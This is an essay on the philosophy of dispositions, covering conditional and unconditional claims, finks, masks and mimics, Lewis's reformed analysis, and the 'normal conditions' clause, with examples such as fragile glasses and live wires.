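# Conditional and unconditional claims about what an agent or system is like

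## What makes a claim conditional or unconditional

A conditional claim describes what something does or is like under a stated condition, as in "the glass will break if it hits the floor" or "she stays calm when her children shout". An unconditional claim includes no condition. Most everyday descriptions are unconditional, such as "the glass is fragile" or "she is patient". Philosophers have studied these sentences closely because their truth still seems to depend on conditions, and it is hard to say which conditions and how.

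A bare claim ascribes a property without stating any condition. "The glass is fragile" and "she is patient" are bare claims, and both can be true when the property is not being displayed. A fragile glass may stand in a cupboard for fifty years and never crack, and a patient woman spends most of her time asleep or with nobody trying her patience. Ryle (1949) argued in *The Concept of Mind* that much talk about minds is of this kind. His examples include a man who is a cigarette-smoker though he is not smoking now, and a sleeping man who knows French.

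Bare claims differ, though, in whether they require any actual behaviour. Ryle held that nobody could be a cigarette-smoker without sometimes smoking, but he allowed, in a passage quoted in *Dispositions and Occurrences* (Alston 1971), that glass may be brittle without ever shattering. Patience is harder to classify. Most people would hesitate to call someone patient who had never had to wait for anything, but it is unclear whether they would doubt the claim itself or only the evidence for it.

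The glass in the cupboard has a disposition, which is a property of tending to behave in a certain way under certain conditions. A thing can have a disposition while those conditions are absent. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (1998), the general criterion is that the behaviour need not actually occur. Philosophers call the behaviour the manifestation (here, breaking) and the event that triggers it the stimulus condition (here, a blow). The background conditions are everything else that must hold for the blow to break the glass, such as an ordinary temperature and the absence of padding.

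The word "fragile" doesn't specify a stimulus or a manifestation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) contrasts such words with phrases that specify both, like "disposed to break in response to being struck", and translating between the two is awkward. Striking is clearly a stimulus for fragility and shattering is a manifestation, but it is less clear whether twisting or shaking counts as a stimulus, or the collapse of a house of cards as a manifestation.

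### Three senses of "unconditional"

A claim is unconditional in the simplest, grammatical sense if the sentence states no condition. All bare claims are unconditional in this sense. A claim may also be unconditional because it is "exceptionless", meaning that it holds in every condition. Or it may be unconditional because of the kind of property it ascribes. Being round or having two arms seems to be a matter of how a thing is, with no reference to what it would do. Philosophers call such properties categorical.

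A claim can be unconditional in one of these senses and not in another. "The glass is fragile" includes no condition, but fragility is a disposition, and a glass hot enough to sag is no longer fragile. "The balloon is round" also includes no condition, and it ascribes a categorical property, but it stops being true when the air goes out. "The balloon is round when full" includes a condition, though the property is still categorical. "He would keep his word whatever it cost him" ascribes a disposition and mentions a range of conditions, but only to rule out exceptions within that range.

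A bare claim tends to have exceptions, and the usual way to remove them is to state the conditions. "Water boils at 100 °C" is bare, and false on a mountain. With "at sea-level pressure" added, the claim is no longer bare, but it comes much closer to holding everywhere. A speaker who leaves the conditions out normally relies on the hearer to supply them. Ryle saw this with "he knows French", which nobody withdraws on finding that the man fails to respond in French when he is drunk or in a panic.

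### Dispositional and categorical properties

The categorical sense is the most disputed because there is no agreed criterion for a categorical property. Under the traditional test, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, a property is a disposition if having it entails that a thing would produce a certain manifestation given a certain stimulus. If having the property entails no such "would" statement, the property is categorical.

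The philosopher D. H. Mellor objected that this test makes triangularity a disposition, though it is supposedly a standard example of a categorical property. If a thing is triangular, then anyone who correctly counted its corners would get three. Elizabeth Prior replied that "correctly" must describe the method of counting and not the result. There could then be worlds with odd laws of nature in which the correct method always gives the wrong number, so being triangular does not entail that a correct count would give three.

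Sungho Choi added the case of a triangle with a built-in feature that would turn it into a rectangle as soon as anyone began to count its corners. It is triangular now, though the count would come to four. He compared it to a glass that has the microstructure of an ordinary fragile glass and a built-in feature that would remove that microstructure at the first blow. He argued that this glass is not fragile. If he is right about both, a thing can be triangular while the matching "would" statement is false, but nothing can be fragile in that situation. Several critics reject his verdict on the glass, which is the weaker of the two because the glass has the very structure that makes other glasses fragile.

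Categorical properties are also relevant to behaviour. Hawthorne (2001) observes in *Causal Structuralism* that being spherical confers a capacity to roll, and some metaphysicians conclude that all genuine properties are ultimately dispositional. The everyday contrast does not depend on how that dispute ends. People who call a ball round describe its shape, from which they can infer that it will roll, whereas calling a glass fragile already means that it breaks easily.

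That is a point about the concept, and it leaves open what the glass is like inside. Alston insisted on this difference between a concept and the state it applies to. He called a predicate purely dispositional if ascribing it amounts to asserting one or more "would" statements. For example, to say that someone believes her boss is coming to dinner might mean, in part, that she would buy Scotch if she wanted to please him, knew he liked it and knew there was none in the house. Even if the whole concept of belief were like that, Alston argued, something could still be going on in the believer, because a purely dispositional concept can apply to a state that has other features.

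*Dispositions*, an encyclopedia entry by Romero and Craver for clinical psychologists, describes a related ambiguity in the word "disposition". Some people use it for a regularity in behaviour, others for whatever property of the individual accounts for the regularity. Only the underlying property can explain anything. Molière mocked a doctor who says that opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue", and explaining a break by fragility is just as empty if "fragile" means only that such things break.

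### From "if" to "would"

Early attempts to define dispositions avoided the word "would". Rudolf Carnap, in *Testability and Meaning* (1936), considered the obvious definition: a thing is soluble in water if and only if, whenever someone puts it into water, it dissolves. This definition fails because, in standard logic, "if A, then B" is true whenever A is false. Carnap imagined a wooden match that he had burnt completely the day before. Nobody ever put it into water or ever will, so the "whenever" clause is true by default, and the match is soluble by this definition. By the same logic, Romero and Craver point out, the shyest boy in the world is an extrovert as long as he stays in solitary confinement.

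Carnap's answer was the reduction sentence, which moves the test to the front:

If someone puts x into water at time t, then x is soluble if and only if x dissolves at t.

In symbols, with W for entering water, S for soluble and D for dissolving, this is ∀x ∀t [W(x, t) → (S(x) ↔ D(x, t))]. This sentence no longer implies that the match is soluble, but it doesn't imply that the match is insoluble either. It also leaves undecided whether a lump of sugar that never leaves a dry bowl is soluble.

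Carnap proposed to narrow the gap with further laws, for instance that two bodies of the same substance are either both soluble or both insoluble. Other pieces of wood have failed to dissolve, so the match is insoluble, and similar reasoning settles the case of the sugar. The solubility of a substance would still be undetermined if no sample of it had ever touched water. Carnap did not regard this as a flaw, because a definition would force scientists to count all the undetermined cases as soluble or all of them as insoluble, when they want to leave them open until they can be decided by research.

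Many philosophers could not accept this. The sugar in the bowl seems to be soluble already, and the boy in his cell is surely still shy. So they used "would" in their definitions, saying that a thing is soluble if it would dissolve if someone put it into water. For Ryle, to call a lump of sugar soluble is to say that it "would dissolve, if submerged anywhere, at any time and ...". Unlike a plain "if" statement, a "would" statement can be false of a match that never gets wet. This account has difficulties with finks (which switch a disposition on or off at the moment of testing), masks (which stop it from showing) and mimics (which imitate it), but nearly all later work starts from it.

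### The response profile

The behaviour of x in condition c, written b(x, c), is what x would do if c held. A condition includes both the stimulus and the background, so dropping a glass onto stone at 20 °C is one condition, and the same drop with the glass in a padded box is another. The response profile of x lists its behaviour in every condition. Mathematically, it is the function that maps each c to b(x, c), with x held fixed.

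Some profiles, or large parts of them, fit into a formula. *Cognitive Abilities as Macroscopic Dispositional Properties* borrows Mellor's example of mass. If a force f acts on a body of mass m, the body accelerates at f/m, so one short expression covers every value of f. The same mass also disposes the body to attract another mass m′ at distance r, with a force proportional to mm′/r². Electric charge is similar, since an electron would undergo different forces at different distances from different charges. Philosophers call a disposition with many pairs of stimulus and manifestation "multi-track". Nobody has a formula for patience or greed, and the profile of each is a long list of which people know only scattered parts.

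The profile leaves out how the behaviour comes about. In *Re-Introducing The Concept of Mind*, Dennett illustrates this with a financial genius who can know everything worth knowing about bank balances and have no idea what mechanisms banks use to maintain them.

In these terms, a claim about behaviour is exceptionless when b(x, c) is the same for every c. Hardly any claim about a glass or a person meets that standard. Calling a glass fragile commits the speaker to some entries in its profile, such as breaking in a fall onto stone, but to nothing about what it does in a furnace. A claim like this, with no conditions stated, therefore covers part of a profile without specifying which part. Its truth depends on the background conditions it takes for granted, called its normal conditions, and what makes them normal is disputed.

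### Having a disposition and acquiring one

A racquetball bounces. According to Texas A&M University's *Fun with freezing carnations, racquetballs*, a racquetball cooled in liquid nitrogen shatters when dropped, but becomes elastic again as it warms up. The Museum of Science's *Liquid Nitrogen & Rubber Experiment* (2024) explains that the long molecular chains that let rubber stretch become rigid at about −320 °F (−196 °C).

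Is a racquetball fragile, then, as it lies on the court? It is not, although a sentence containing both "if" and "fragile" is true of it. Compare:

- The glass is now such that, if something struck it, it would break.
- If someone cooled the ball in liquid nitrogen, the ball would then be such that, if something struck it, it would break.

Fragility is conditional in content, since it concerns what would happen if the glass were struck. But the glass has this property unconditionally, because it is already fragile before any blow. The sentence about the ball has a further "if" in front, which governs whether the ball has the property at all. Logicians call this a difference of scope.

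"Unconditionally" here means outright and at present, not forever. Ryle noted that claims about dispositions have tenses like any other claims; for example, we can say that a man was a smoker for a year, or that the rubber began to lose its elasticity last summer.

The same difference of scope applies to people. Suppose Paul and Peter are both asleep. Paul knows French, and Peter does not but would learn it within two years of moving to Lyon. Neither is speaking French, but each would speak it under some condition. Waking Paul and talking to him would elicit an ability he already has, while Peter would have to acquire that ability by living in Lyon.

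A response profile alone does not show whether a thing has a trait now or would have it only after being changed. The profile of the rubber ball lying on the court includes "shatters when dropped after a bath in liquid nitrogen", just as the profile of the glass includes "shatters when dropped". The difference is that the cold changes the ball before it falls, while the glass is unchanged until it hits the floor. This is easy to establish for rubber, but often not for people. If a patient woman snaps at everyone after three nights without sleep, she may have temporarily stopped being patient, or she may still be patient but too tired to show it. "She would be patient if she slept" fits both descriptions.

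### Relational claims

Some bare claims leave out both a condition and what the property is relative to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that people who say "arsenic is poisonous" usually mean that it is poisonous to humans, and the stimulus condition is that a human swallows it. Among vets, "poisonous" may stand for a different disposition, where a dog or a bird does the swallowing. A relational claim ascribes a property that a thing has only in relation to something else, whether or not the speaker names that other thing.

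"Poisonous to humans" and "poisonous to dogs" stand for two dispositions, and a substance can have either without the other. This differs from the multi-track pattern, in which a single disposition, such as an electron's charge, covers countless distances. Chocolate is poisonous to dogs and harmless to most people, so a vet who calls it poisonous and a confectioner who denies it may both be right, and no further experiment on chocolate would settle the matter until they said which creature they meant. The claim is still conditional once the creature is named, because chocolate poisons a dog only if the dog eats it. A relational claim also need not ascribe an extrinsic property, which a perfect duplicate could lack because its surroundings differ. An exact copy of a dose of arsenic, for example, would presumably be just as poisonous to humans.

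## Why a simple "if" statement does not capture a disposition

Replacing Carnap's "whenever" with "would" stopped the burnt match from counting as soluble. The definition that resulted is the simple conditional analysis:

x is disposed to M when C if and only if x would M if C were the case.

Here C is the stimulus condition and M is the manifestation. A glass is disposed to break when struck if and only if it would break if someone struck it. Similarly, in an example from David Lewis's *Finkish Dispositions* (1997), an irascible man is one who would become angry if somebody provoked him.

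Ryle, Nelson Goodman and W. V. Quine all endorsed this analysis, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Goodman found dispositions "ethereal" compared with size and shape, because a glass that never breaks seems to differ from a steel cup only in what might happen to it. The analysis is appealing because it refers only to two possible events, the blow and the breaking, and not to any mysterious property. *On Two Recent Defenses of The Simple Conditional Analysis of Disposition-Ascriptions* notes that it also appealed to philosophers who wanted to explain beliefs, meanings, colours or values in terms of dispositions, because they could hope to reduce those to possible events too.

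"If and only if" combines two claims, and either can be false while the other is true. The first is that anything disposed to M when C would M if C. The second is the converse, that anything that would M if C is disposed to M when C.

### Finks

C. B. Martin published the most famous counterexample in 1994. A wire is live if and only if it is disposed to conduct electricity when a conductor touches it. Martin imagined a dead wire connected to a machine, the electro-fink, which detects any contact with a conductor and makes the wire live for as long as the contact lasts. While nothing is touching the wire, it is dead, yet it would conduct if a conductor touched it. The "would" statement is therefore true even though the wire lacks the disposition, so the statement does not imply the disposition.

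The machine can also run on a reverse cycle, in which the wire is live but the machine makes it dead as soon as a conductor touches it. The wire has the disposition but would not conduct if touched, so the inference from the disposition to the conditional fails as well. A fink differs from the racquetball case because a single event both changes the thing and tests it, while cooling the ball and dropping it were separate events.

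One objection concerns the machine's timing. If the machine takes a moment to work, some current flows first, so the live wire would conduct. If it takes no time, the case is so far from real physics that we need not trust our intuitions about it. Lewis answered that many dispositions take time to produce their effects. Suppose the effect is a current strong enough, and lasting long enough, to electrocute someone. Then the machine only needs to stop the current before it has lasted that long, which a sensitive circuit-breaker could do.

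Another objection is that the wire has a compound disposition, to conduct and to stop being a conductor on contact, and that our mistake is to consider only the first half. Lewis replied with a case in which the object itself has no disposition to change. A sorcerer is fond of one glass from a production line and has resolved that, if anything ever strikes it, he will cast a spell to make it sturdy. He does nothing to it until then, so it is an exact duplicate of the other glasses from the line. Those glasses are fragile, so Lewis concluded that this one is fragile too, though it would not break if struck. His argument assumes that exact duplicates under the same laws of nature have the same dispositions, which some philosophers reject.

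### Masks and mimics

A fragile glass packed in foam would not break if someone struck it. Mark Johnston and Alexander Bird used cases like this against the simple analysis. As with the reverse cycle, the disposition is present but the "would" statement is false. Here, though, striking the glass does not change it, and the packing only masks its fragility. Bird also gives the example of a nuclear pile that is disposed to chain-react but does not while its boron rods are down.

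The patient woman who snaps when she has not slept may be another case of masking. Michael Fara gave a similar example of someone who is disposed to fall asleep when tired but is kept awake by street noise, which he called a mask. Schlosser doubts this in *Lewis' conditional analysis of dispositions revisited and revised*, because the brain's processing of the noise may interfere with the state that the disposition depends on. Often we cannot check whether a person's underlying state has changed, as we can with a packed glass.

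Mimics are a problem for the other inference, from the conditional to the disposition. Lewis took his example from Daniel Nolan. A styrofoam dish makes a distinctive sound when struck, and the Hater of Styrofoam, who is within earshot, tears apart any dish he hears. The dish would therefore break if struck, yet it isn't fragile. The blow doesn't make it fragile either, the way contact makes the dead wire live. Schlosser mentions a cruder case, an iron cooking pot attached to a grenade with a detonator so sensitive that a knock would set it off.

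### Lewis's reformed analysis

Martin concluded that nobody can explain dispositions in terms of anything else. Lewis thought a more complicated "would" statement might still succeed. He started from the causal basis of a disposition, which is the property of the thing that would join with the stimulus to cause the manifestation. For a glass this is presumably something in its molecular structure, and other fragile things may have other bases. With slight changes of wording, his reformed analysis is:

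x is disposed at time t to M when C if and only if, for some intrinsic property B that x has at t, and some later time t′: if C came about at t and x kept B until t′, then C and x's having B would together be an x-complete cause of x's doing M.

A cause is "x-complete" if it includes every intrinsic property of x that contributes to the effect, though it may leave out things outside x.

The requirement that x keep B is what deals with finks. Let S stand for something striking the sorcerer's glass, B for the glass having its brittle structure, K for its breaking, and □→ for "if the first were so, the second would be". Two statements are then true together:

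S □→ ¬B

(S ∧ B) □→ K

If something struck the glass, it would lose its brittle structure, because the sorcerer would act. If something struck the glass and it kept that structure, it would break. Both claims can be true because the second concerns a more remote possibility, in which the spell fails. Lewis's analysis uses the second claim, so the glass is fragile. The dead wire is not live because the machine has not yet given it the property that would carry the current.

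The rest of the formula excludes unwanted candidates for B. Suppose the sorcerer would turn a tough plastic cup brittle the moment anything struck it. If the formula only required the cup to break while keeping B, its colour could serve as B, and the cup would count as fragile. B therefore has to be a cause of the breaking. It also has to be x-complete, because a cup might already have half the structure needed for breaking and acquire the other half on impact.

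Lewis considered a shorter version, in which a glass is fragile if it would break when struck while its intrinsic character stayed the same. But a glass whose intrinsic character did not change at all could not bend or vibrate, so it would not break.

Masks and mimics are still counterexamples to the formula. The packed glass keeps its molecular structure throughout the blow but does not break, so the formula implies that it is not disposed to break when struck. The styrofoam dish keeps the structure that produces its sound, and that structure and the blow together cause its destruction, so the formula implies that the dish is disposed to break when struck.

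Lewis thought these cases showed only that we must be careful when translating particular words into a stimulus and a response. "Fragile" suggests breaking by a direct and standard process, which excludes the Hater, so calling the dish fragile would be misleading at best. But "lethal" covers indirect processes too, since everyone calls HIV a lethal virus even though it kills by weakening the body's defences against other infections. A poison is something that kills if someone swallows it without its antidote, so a person who survives by taking the antidote is not a counterexample.

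### The defence of the simple analysis

Sungho Choi and Lars Gundersen defended the simple analysis in the same way. On their view, the packed glass is disposed to break when struck without packing, not simply when struck, and it would break if struck without packing. The same treatment works for finks and mimics.

| Case | Would it respond as things stand? | Would it respond without the interference? |
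|---|---|---|
| Dead wire with electro-fink | Yes | No |
| Live wire with reverse-cycle fink | No | Yes |
| Fragile glass in packing | No | Yes |
| Styrofoam dish near the Hater | Yes | No |

The phrase "disposed to M when C", as Choi and Gundersen understand it, matches the answers in the first column, while the ordinary words "live" and "fragile" match those in the second. So Choi defines a fragile thing as one that would break in the way typical of fragile things if something struck it with no finks, masks or mimics present. This definition gives the usual verdict in every row without mentioning a causal basis. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits Choi with handling all the cases in one way, whereas Lewis needs a separate device for each.

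Gundersen relied instead on the idea that "would" statements need to hold only in standard or sufficiently nearby environments. He admitted that it is hard to say which environments those are.

*On Two Recent Defenses* argues that both defences are either unfinished or circular. Choi would have to list everything that could interfere, which he himself called "a nontrivial and indeed hard problem". The obvious shortcut, "nothing stops it from showing its fragility", uses the concept it is supposed to define. The same objection applies to appeals to normal conditions in general.

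The defence also fits poorly with ordinary language. In *On dispositional masks*, Turyn observes that a glass in an ordinary kitchen seems disposed to break when dropped, and that this looks like a complete description. The defence implies that the description is incomplete until someone adds whether the glass is in bubble wrap, how hard the floor is, and so on. Neither ordinary speakers nor scientists specify all of that. David Manley and Ryan Wasserman raised a different objection, about sturdy things with a single weak spot.

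The defence also means that two exact duplicates can have different dispositions because one is in a box and the other is not. Lewis used the sorcerer's glass to rule this out, yet his own formula allows it for masks, since it implies that the unpacked glass is disposed to break when struck and that its packed duplicate is not. Critics see a tension here, and I think they are right about the formula, although Lewis's comments on masks are more cautious. He suggested that the choice between a masked disposition and a more specific one might be a mere difference in book-keeping, but the formula leaves no such choice. Choi (2009), in *The Conditional Analysis of dispositions and the intrinsic dispositions thesis*, argued that the principle about duplicates, properly understood, threatens neither analysis.

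In *Minkish dispositions*, Hájek agrees that the sorcerer's glass is fragile and that the wire on the reverse cycle is live, but he denies that the glass is disposed to break when struck or that the wire is disposed to conduct when touched. He thinks what a thing is disposed to do depends on where it is, so a match in a kitchen is disposed to light while its duplicate in a vacuum is not. He blames the phrase "disposed to give response r to stimulus s", which nobody uses outside philosophy. If he is right, finks refute the simple analysis as an account of words like "fragile", but not as an account of that phrase. Bare claims use words like "fragile", so the refutation still applies to them.

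### When the interference comes from inside

The sorcerer, the packing and the Hater are all outside the thing they affect. Now suppose a man has a quick temper, but his own self-control always stops the anger once somebody provokes him. Is he irritable? His self-control is an intrinsic fink if it removes the disposition, and an intrinsic mask if it leaves the disposition in place and only blocks the anger. Comparing him with an exact duplicate does not help, because the duplicate would have the same self-control.

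Choi's position implies that the man is not irritable, because Choi denies that a thing's own properties can fink its dispositions. For the same reason, he denied that a glass with a built-in safeguard is fragile. Kittle (2015), in *Powers opposed and intrinsic finks*, explains that Choi saw no clear difference between cases where an intrinsic fink seems plausible and cases where it would be absurd, so he rejected them all. It would be absurd, for instance, to say that a steel bar is fragile but that its own toughness always prevents it from breaking.

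Handfield and Bird take a similar position on rule-following in *Dispositions, Rules, and Finks*. Some philosophers had explained people's mistakes in following a rule by saying that they are disposed to follow it but that something else in them sometimes interferes. Handfield and Bird reply that some of what interferes is a relatively permanent part of the person, so it counts against the person having any straightforward disposition to follow the rule.

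Randolph Clarke disagreed with Choi in 2008. In Clarke's example, as Kittle describes it, a strong man acquires an intrinsic property that saps his strength only when he touches a heavy object, so he would never lift anything heavy. Until he touches one, he has the same muscles as other strong men. If a machine outside him had the same effect, most people would say that he was strong and that the machine was interfering. Ashwell (2010) argued that anyone who accepts finks and masks should accept intrinsic ones, and Anthony Everett also defended intrinsic mimics.

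Choi explains some of these cases differently, saying that a football player who drops the ball on his way to the end zone has a disposition to score that works only some of the time. Turyn accepts this for the football player but not for drunkenness, which is a state of the drinker that interferes with what he can otherwise do. It would be strange to say that Ryle's French speaker stops knowing French every time he gets drunk.

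Lewis's formula implies that something with a built-in safeguard can have two opposite dispositions at once. A glass of this kind is disposed to break when struck because of one property, and disposed not to break because of another. Lewis called this surprising but unobjectionable. By the same reasoning, the self-controlled man is both disposed to get angry and disposed not to. This leaves open whether we should call him irritable.

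The answer seems to depend on how his self-control works. Lewis noted that when a disposition takes time to operate, as vexation does, a fink can stop the process midway while leaving the disposition to begin it intact. If insults make the man's temper rise before he masters it, he reacts in a way a placid man would not, and "irritable" is a fair description even if his colleagues would never guess it. If insults provoke no anger in him at all, the case for calling him irritable is much weaker. It rests only on some structure that would produce anger in a different man, and the steel bar example shows why Choi did not want to rely on that.

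### Glasses that might not break

These cases all involve some kind of interference, but Hájek argues that an ordinary wine glass on an ordinary table is enough to refute the simple analysis. Suppose that breaking is a matter of chance, and that the glass would have a 90% chance of breaking if someone struck it. Then it might survive, so it is false that it would break, yet it is still fragile. Hájek calls a disposition "minkish" if a thing has it but might not display it when the stimulus occurs, and he suspects that most, perhaps all, fragile glasses are minkishly fragile.

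Some philosophers reject the step from "the glass might not break" to "it is false that it would break". They hold that there is a fact about what the glass would do, though nobody can know it. Hájek answers them by supposing that someone actually strikes the glass and it survives. Then it is plainly false that the glass would break if struck. Yet people would say that it had been lucky, which makes sense only if it was fragile.

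In his other case, the breaking itself does not involve chance. A glass might be delicate except for one strong patch covering a tenth of its surface. A blow might land on the patch, so again it is false that the glass would break if someone struck it. The case also refutes the amended claim that a fragile glass would *probably* break if struck. If the chance of breaking is close to 0 on the patch and close to 1 everywhere else, it is false that the glass would have a high chance of breaking if struck, because the blow might land on the patch.

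Lewis's reformed analysis has the same weakness. It requires the blow and the structure of the glass to cause a breaking, which they don't do if the lucky glass stays whole. Choi's defense of the simple analysis also has this problem. He counted it as an advantage that, on the simple analysis, anything disposed to break when struck must break if it is struck, but Hájek thinks hardly anything would have the disposition by that standard. Describing the circumstances more specifically doesn't help if the laws of nature involve chance, as Turyn points out, because even a complete description can leave open whether the glass breaks.

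### A repair with structural equations

Friend (2023), in *Structural Equations and Analysis of Dispositions*, replaces the single "would" statement with an equation of the kind that scientists use to model causes. His main example is buoyancy. Let L be 1 if a thing is in a liquid and 0 if not, let R be 1 if it rises and 0 if not, and let U be 1 if it is buoyant and 0 if not. In the simplest situation

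R ⇐ U × L

where the arrow means that the value on the left depends causally on the values on the right. For a buoyant thing U is 1, and the equation reduces to R ⇐ L.

This equation contains two "would" statements: the thing would rise if it were in a liquid, and it would not rise otherwise. A stone being pulled up by a fishing line would rise if it were in water, so the simple analysis counts it as buoyant. The second statement excludes the stone because it would also rise out of the water. If the variables can take more than two values, one equation can also relate every density of liquid to a speed of rising, and so cover a large part of a response profile.

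Now tie a buoyant thing to a weight, and let W be 1 when the weight is attached:

R ⇐ U × L × (1 − W)

The thing no longer rises, but setting U to 1 and W to 0 restores R ⇐ L. Friend therefore proposes that a thing is buoyant if and only if R ⇐ L is a special case of some true equation for its rising. Finks need an extra equation. If a thing corrodes on contact with liquid and loses its buoyancy, the extra equation is U ⇐ 1 − L, and holding U at 1 again gives R ⇐ L. To exclude mimics, such as an object that a chemical reaction drives upwards, Friend adds that the special case must hold because of the kind of process typical of buoyancy.

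The account also covers cases where something interferes, which the qualifier "so long as nothing interferes" leaves out. A buoyant object that is tied down still pulls on its tether, as one would expect if the liquid's effect is one of several that together determine what the object does.

The definition seems too loose, because R ⇐ U × L is also true of a brick, and setting U to 1 gives R ⇐ L for the brick too. Either U has to stay at the brick's actual value of 0, or the requirement about the process has to exclude the brick. The first option is close to Lewis's idea of holding a thing's basis fixed, but it holds fixed the disposition that the account is meant to explain.

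Friend admits that his account does not yet handle minkish dispositions. He suggests replacing the manifestation with a set of probabilities, so that a blow would give the glass a 90% chance of breaking. That would deal with the chancy glass, but to deal with the glass with a strong patch, the account would also need a variable for where the blow lands.

Even if a repair along these lines succeeds, either the plain "would" statement or the bare claim can still be true without the other. A vase in a well-packed crate may be as fragile as any other, though it would survive a fall while packed. The wire on Martin's machine would conduct if touched, but it is dead until then.

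## The unstated clause "under normal conditions"

The vase in its crate is fragile, yet it would survive a fall. Most people would see no puzzle in this, because they would add that it would break in normal conditions. Many philosophers give the same answer. They propose that a bare claim carries a hidden clause such as "other things being equal" (in Latin, *ceteris paribus*) or "in standard conditions". For fragility, the proposal is:

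x is fragile if and only if, other things being equal, x would break if something struck it.

Martin anticipated this answer when he introduced the electro-fink. Schrenk (2010), in *Antidotes for Dispositional Essentialism*, quotes Martin as conceding that conditionals of this sort are "always understood to carry a saving clause". With that clause, the electro-fink is no longer a counterexample, because other things are not equal when a machine is set to change the wire.

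The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports general agreement that words like "fragile" involve such a clause. The main versions differ in how they word it and where they put it. Stephen Mumford used "in ideal conditions". He thought infinitely many things could mask a disposition, so no list of exclusions would be complete. His claim was also weaker than the formula above. He held that anyone who understands "fragile" knows that a fragile thing would break in ideal conditions, but that a thing that would break in ideal conditions need not be fragile. Wolfgang Malzkorn referred instead to normal conditions, which can differ from one disposition to another.

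Choi's exclusion of finks, masks and mimics is another version of the clause, and he treats it as part of the everyday word's meaning on every occasion. On his view, context decides which creature "poisonous" concerns, but not whether to exclude antidotes. Choi leaves the phrase "disposed to M when C" unqualified. Jesse Steinberg attached "other things being equal" to that phrase as well, so on his account even the packed glass is disposed to break when struck.

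It matters whether the clause says "ideal conditions" or "normal conditions". Turyn reports Manley and Wasserman's objection to "ideal conditions", which is that a sheet of paper would break if someone dropped it in conditions ideal for breaking it, but paper is not fragile. Mumford could reply that he meant conditions ideal for showing fragility, but that reply is open to the same charge of circularity as Choi's definition. "Normal conditions" correctly excludes paper, which survives any normal fall, but only because we already have some idea of what a normal fall is.

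### The vacuity objection

Martin also had an objection to the saving clause, and it applies to every wording. Yli-Vakkuri (2010), in *Conditional and Habitual Analyses of Disposition Ascriptions*, restates it, and other philosophers have pressed a closely related charge of emptiness. Together they run as follows:

1. The clause must exclude every case in which a fragile thing would survive a blow or a sturdy thing would break. Otherwise the counterexamples return.
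2. These cases have no limit and no physical feature in common. They include sorcerers, foam linings, antidotes and angry styrofoam-haters.
3. All they share is that the thing's disposition and its behaviour come apart.
4. So a general description of them must either mention the disposition or mention only the behaviour.
5. If it mentions the disposition, the definition is circular, because nobody could apply it without already knowing what fragility is.
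6. If it mentions only the behaviour, the excluded cases are simply those in which something strikes the thing and it doesn't break. The definition then amounts to "it would break if struck, unless it didn't", which is true of an anvil.

The same worry applies to scientific laws. *Can Capacities rescue us from Ceteris Paribus Laws?* describes the danger that a law with such a clause states only that every F is a G "unless not".

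Circularity and triviality are different faults, though philosophers often call the whole argument the vacuity objection. It is hard to believe that people mean something trivial by the clause, since nobody thinks an anvil would break if struck in normal conditions. People also often use open-ended clauses without making their statements empty. "The shop opens at nine, unless it's a holiday or the owner is ill or something like that" has no complete list of exceptions, but it is plainly false if the owner never turns up before ten. Martin drew only the conclusion about circularity. He allowed that some conditional with a saving clause is equivalent to "the wire is live", but denied that anyone could understand the clause without first understanding "live".

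Mellor and Jesse Steinberg replied that the risk of vacuity is harmless. Jesse and Alan Steinberg later tried to remove the risk by spelling out the clause in causal terms. This looks promising for the packed glass, where an engineer could trace the blow through the foam without using the word "fragile". It would be harder for a woman who snaps after three nights without sleep, because nobody can yet trace the process that leads from provocation to a patient response.

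Smith, in *Ceteris Paribus Conditionals and Comparative Normalcy*, focuses on the logic of the clause. He treats conditionals that contain it as "variably strict", which means that the "if" part determines which possibilities one has to check. Roughly, one looks at the most normal situations in which something strikes the glass and asks whether it breaks in all of them. "Other things being equal, it would break if struck" can then be true while "other things being equal, it would break if struck inside a padded crate" is false, because the second conditional is checked against the most normal situations involving a padded crate. This gives the clause a consistent logic, but it assumes a ranking of situations by how normal they are.

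The circularity makes it impossible to explain dispositions away with this clause, but it is acceptable if the aim is only to know what a bare claim commits a speaker to. Even then, we cannot use the clause to settle a disputed case. People who think the self-controlled man is irritable will treat his self-control as an interference, and people who don't will count it among his normal conditions.

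### What makes conditions normal

The simplest account, on which normal conditions are the most frequent ones, has trouble because interference can also be frequent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people routinely pack very fragile and valuable objects, and that a common household device, which George Molnar identified as the fuse, is a reverse-cycle fink. If "normal" meant "usual", an antique vase that spent most of its life in crates would not be fragile, and better packing by removal firms would make vases in general less fragile.

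Ruth Millikan's example of sperm cells, in *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984), raises a similar problem. Sperm are for fertilising eggs, but most of them meet conditions in which they fail, and nearly all die without fertilising one. A fire extinguisher that hangs unused on a wall for twenty years raises a different problem, because it has never been exposed to a fire. There are no cases to count unless we include other extinguishers of the same model, and most of those may have hung unused too.

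Millikan's own account defines a thing's proper function by its history, as whatever its ancestors did that helps explain why things of that kind kept being produced. Normal conditions are those in which the ancestors succeeded, even if they rarely did. Every sperm cell comes from a line of animals conceived when a sperm reached an egg, so an egg within reach is a normal condition for it. Similarly, the extinguisher's designers had in mind a fire within range and a person to pull the pin, so those conditions are normal for it even if they never arise. But many dispositions, such as an icicle's fragility or arsenic's toxicity, have nothing to do with a function.

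If normal conditions are instead those free of interference, the icicle causes no difficulty. But some failures happen because something is missing. Fara (2005), in *Dispositions and Habituals*, describes pastries that do not go bad because a baker has lacquered them for display, and wood that does not burn when heated in a vacuum chamber. The lacquer interferes with decay, but the wood only lacks oxygen. So the account needs a list of what must be present as well as what must be absent, and a way to determine what interferes with what. Boron rods interfere with a nuclear pile's disposition to chain-react, but the people who run the reactor consider the rods part of its normal state and would treat their sudden removal as an emergency. One can say that the rods are interfering only if one has already ascribed the disposition, which is the circularity Martin complained of.

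On the remaining account, normal conditions are the ones the speaker has in mind. Turyn borrows an example from the philosopher Fisher, in which an interior designer says that a television is disposed to break when dropped and a construction worker says that it is not. Both are right, because the designer is thinking of ordinary households and the construction worker of building sites. Similarly, a fire inspector who calls an extinguisher effective is thinking of fires, while a fertility doctor who calls a sperm sample healthy may be thinking of a laboratory dish.

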